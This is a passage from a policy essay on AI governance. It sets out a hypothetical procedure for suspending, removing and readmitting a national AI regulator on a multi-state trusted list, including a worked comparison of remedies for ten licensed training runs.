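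### What recent proposals cover

Recent proposals deal mainly with cancelling a certificate, disciplining a state or leaving an agreement. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes certificates for individual AI systems. An authority could suspend a certificate after a serious incident or if the evidence behind it proved inaccurate. It would record the suspension in public logs so that regulators, insurers and operators all saw the same status.

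The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have an Executive Council rule on alleged violations. The council could demand more monitoring of a country or make it give up AI hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies how countries might relax or leave an agreement that caps the computing power used for training.

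These plans do not cover an unfit regulator. Its failings may cast doubt on every licence it has issued, so cancelling them one at a time is too slow, but its government may not have violated the treaty.

### A hypothetical procedure: getting onto the list

The following procedure, including its numbers and deadlines, is hypothetical. Twelve states keep a trusted list of the regulators whose licences they accept. Nine must agree to change the list, so four can block a change. Country B is one of the twelve.

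To join the list, a regulator must have the legal power to demand information, refuse a licence and stop a training run. Britain's AI Security Institute would fail this test because it cannot compel disclosure or block a deployment (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026).

The regulator must also publish its rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that a proper review differs from official discretion in having published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and accountability. She criticises the White House for keeping secret a framework under which the government may examine models for up to 30 days before release. She accepts that some test methods must remain classified, but points out that the government has long published the technical thresholds in export-control rules while keeping its assessment methods secret. B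 could likewise publish its thresholds and keep some test methods classified.

Members could get some early evidence from existing arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly by whether their national accreditation body has signed a mutual recognition arrangement of the IAF or ILAC, two international networks of such bodies. It also checks for agreements with other countries on regulating AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) suggests certification and assurance as a way to connect different national systems. Such arrangements show that other organisations have some confidence in a country's auditors, but not that its AI regulator can recognise a dangerous training plan.

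Pakistan's exam rules also looked adequate on paper, so the members should test how well each applicant authority performs. They could send it a few realistic licence applications with hidden faults, such as a security report that describes a different data centre, and see whether its staff notice.

Finally, B must agree to four conditions before it joins:

- B enters each licence, on the day of issue, in a public register that somebody else runs.
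- B deposits an encrypted copy of its evaluation files outside its control, which investigators can open only with the members' approval.
- B names a reserve issuer.
- B accepts that the members may suspend it before a hearing.

### Reporting and emergency suspension

To avoid a repeat of DigiNotar's silence, B's regulator must report any break-in, stolen key or improperly issued licence within 24 hours, even if it does not yet know the extent of the problem. Operators and the regulator's employees may also report directly to the members. Heim and colleagues suggested a whistleblower scheme for cases where an operator and a developer have close financial ties, and a regulator's staff need one at least as much.

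Suppose B has issued ten licences for runs that are now under way. An employee reports that B issued three of them without the required evaluations, but she does not know which three.

Any four members can then suspend B for 30 days. During that time, operators in the other countries refuse new licences from B, but runs already under way continue unless the members decide otherwise. Four votes are enough because the suspension is short and does not by itself stop current runs. The same members cannot suspend B again on the same evidence.

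The draft treaty of 2025 has an even faster timetable, with rulings within hours or days, so that countries will be willing to wait for a ruling before acting alone. The commentary on the draft concedes that no agreement can prevent a country from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. A could therefore still refuse B's licences on its own territory, subject to outside review by a fixed date.

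Investigators from countries without a competing AI industry then open the deposited files, question B's staff and report by day 30. They compare the register with the evaluation files, so B cannot hide a missing evaluation by writing one afterwards.

### What happens to the ten runs

Six of the ten runs are in B's own data centres, including two of the three without evaluations. The other four are abroad. Call a run unsound if B did not make the required evaluation, even though the model may turn out to be harmless. If everyone complies and the second examiner makes no mistakes, the possible remedies have these results:

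| Remedy | Unsound runs that continue | Sound runs that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal of B, with all its licences | 0 | 7 |
| Cut-off date, starting today | 3 | 0 |
| Scope limit, accepting B's licences only for runs inside B | 2 | 3 |
| Re-examination by another issuer while the runs continue | 3 at first, 0 at the end | 0 |
| Re-examination by another issuer while the runs pause | 0 | 7 at first, 0 at the end |

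The choice among the first three depends on how the harm from letting an unsound run finish, *u*, compares with the harm from stopping a sound one, *s*. Immediate removal causes a total harm of 7*s*, the cut-off 3*u*, and the scope limit 2*u* + 3*s*. Immediate removal is better than the cut-off if *u* is more than about 2.3 times *s*.

The scope limit is never the best of the three options here. Its loss is lower than the cut-off's only if *u* is more than 3*s*, and lower than removal's only if *u* is less than 2*s*, and these cannot both be true. The limit rejects the four licences for runs abroad, of which only one is unsound, so it does slightly worse than rejecting four licences at random. If two of the three unsound licences were for runs abroad, the limit's loss would be *u* + 2*s*, and it would be the best choice whenever *u* was between *s* and 5*s*. Members should therefore use a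 scope limit only when the unsound licences are concentrated in the part they plan to reject.

A scope limit also has to rest on something people can check. The American restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied only to foreigners, but Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. A limit by chip location is practical because operators know where their chips are, but a limit by the nationality of a developer's owners could be much harder to apply.

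Removal is also weaker in practice than in the table. If B's government tells its operators to ignore the decision, the six runs inside B continue, and only the four abroad stop. Removal then has the same effect on current runs as the scope limit.

A cut-off can work much better if the members know when the trouble began. Suppose the investigators find that B's chief evaluator left on 1 March and that B then issued five licences, including all three unsound ones. If the members reject every licence B issued after 1 March, no unsound run continues and only two sound runs stop. The independent register makes this possible, but the investigators must be confident that B's evaluations were adequate before March.

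Re-examination gives the best final result in this example, but it is slow. If the reserve issuer has two teams and each needs two weeks per licence, the work takes ten weeks and the average licence waits six weeks for a decision. If the runs continue meanwhile and the teams take the files in random order, the three unsound runs get a combined average of 18 weeks of training. If all the runs pause, the seven sound ones lose a combined average of 42 weeks. A developer can usually resume a paused run from a saved copy of the model, but still has to pay for idle chips.

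The teams should therefore start with the largest runs and those closest to completion, and pause only these. The reserve issuer will also make mistakes. If it misjudges one licence in ten, it will on average let 0.3 unsound runs continue and stop 0.7 sound ones. This is still far better than any remedy that treats all ten alike.

### The vote, the appeal and the way back

The members' published scale of faults and remedies has three levels. A regulator that files late reports gets a deadline. One with too few qualified evaluators needs the reserve issuer's signature on each new licence until it has hired more. One that has skipped evaluations on purpose or hidden a serious fault is removed.

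Suppose the investigators find that B skipped the three evaluations on purpose, and the members vote on removal on day 40. B votes against, so it needs only three allies to block removal. Taking away B's vote makes no difference by itself, because three allies can still block removal if nine of the remaining eleven members must agree. The members would also have to lower the threshold to eight, so that B would need four allies.

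If the vote succeeds, B can appeal to a panel whose members took no part in the investigation or the vote. The removal stays in force during the appeal, and the panel rules within 60 days, by day 100. B might respond by leaving the agreement. Finke recommended four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements. But if B gave notice on the day it was suspended, it would still be bound by the agreement when the panel ruled.

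To be readmitted, B should publish evidence that it has corrected each fault, and inspectors should visit within 60 days. If they confirm the corrections, B returns to the list unless nine members object. Requiring another nine votes in favour would mean that four of B's rivals could keep it out forever. The reserve issuer co-signs B's first five new licences. If the inspectors cannot visit for reasons unrelated to B's conduct, B could return provisionally on the same terms, so that it does not wait for years as Syria and Yemen have on the FATF's list.

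### Who should keep the list

A treaty body open to all countries would have the best claim to judge a national regulator, because B would have agreed to its rules in advance. It could also include both the United States and China, but it would be slow to create. The leaders' call for a possible UN institution had more than 30 supporters by the end of October 2026, according to PYMNTS, and the General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that serious global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

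A club of like-minded states could start sooner. Heim and colleagues, like Belfield, suggested withholding advanced chips from countries without adequate oversight. They warned, however, that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the club kept its lead in making chips. Some countries might also stay outside the club and attract developers with weaker rules, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. Club members would also find it easier to remove a rival's regulator than an ally's.

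Cloud operators could act fastest if they kept the list of acceptable regulators themselves. The nearest existing plan is Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body. TechCentral reports that he modelled it on Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight, and wanted independent experts to hold most of the board seats. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. A similar body could keep the list.

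But operators are badly placed to judge a regulator. According to Heim and colleagues, operators can measure how much computing power a customer uses, and software has identified types of AI workload with 95% accuracy in research tests. So they could notice a run much larger than its licence allowed. In 2024 they could not confirm that a developer had carried out a particular evaluation without seeing its code and data, so they would probably miss B's fault.

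Operators also have a worse conflict of interest than browser makers, which usually gained little from accepting a bad CA. A cloud company could earn a great deal from accepting a bad licence. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in leading developers. Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such arrangements.

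The club is the most realistic choice for a first list because it needs the fewest governments to agree and its members control something other countries want. It should admit any country whose regulator passes the published tests, and people from outside the club should hear appeals. Operators should enforce the list and report suspicious runs, but not decide which regulators are on it.

### Sovereignty and political misuse

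B's government may object that foreigners have no right to judge its regulator. Finke argues that a country is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. He also argues that if the great powers had no technical means to halt one another's runs, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A procedure that B considers humiliating could therefore lead it to leave the agreement.

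Part of the answer is that removal does not cancel B's licences under B's own law. It only decides whether other countries accept those licences in their own data centres, which is their sovereign right to decide. This answer is much weaker if the club also cuts off B's supply of chips, because B would then have little choice but to obey. The club should cut off chips only for deliberate violations, not because a regulator is short of staff.

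Groups on opposite sides of American politics fear political misuse. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that a body that approves AI models in advance would probably punish companies that politicians dislike. The progressive Center for American Progress fears corruption and retaliation in the White House's informal control of releases. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that governments will take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, but worries that the power will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

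These critics mostly worry that a government will refuse or restrict a company unfairly, and a removal procedure built around bad licences would miss this. If B refuses a developer for political reasons, there is no licence to examine. The members could require every regulator to give written reasons for a refusal and let investigators read them, but they still could not make B grant the licence.

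The members might misuse the procedure themselves. Four hostile states could suspend B just before one of its developers needed a licence for a large run abroad. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a leading developer delayed by 30 days could lose roughly a seventh of such a lead. The appeal panel should therefore review every suspension afterwards, and a state that supported one without reasonable evidence should lose its right to start another for a year.
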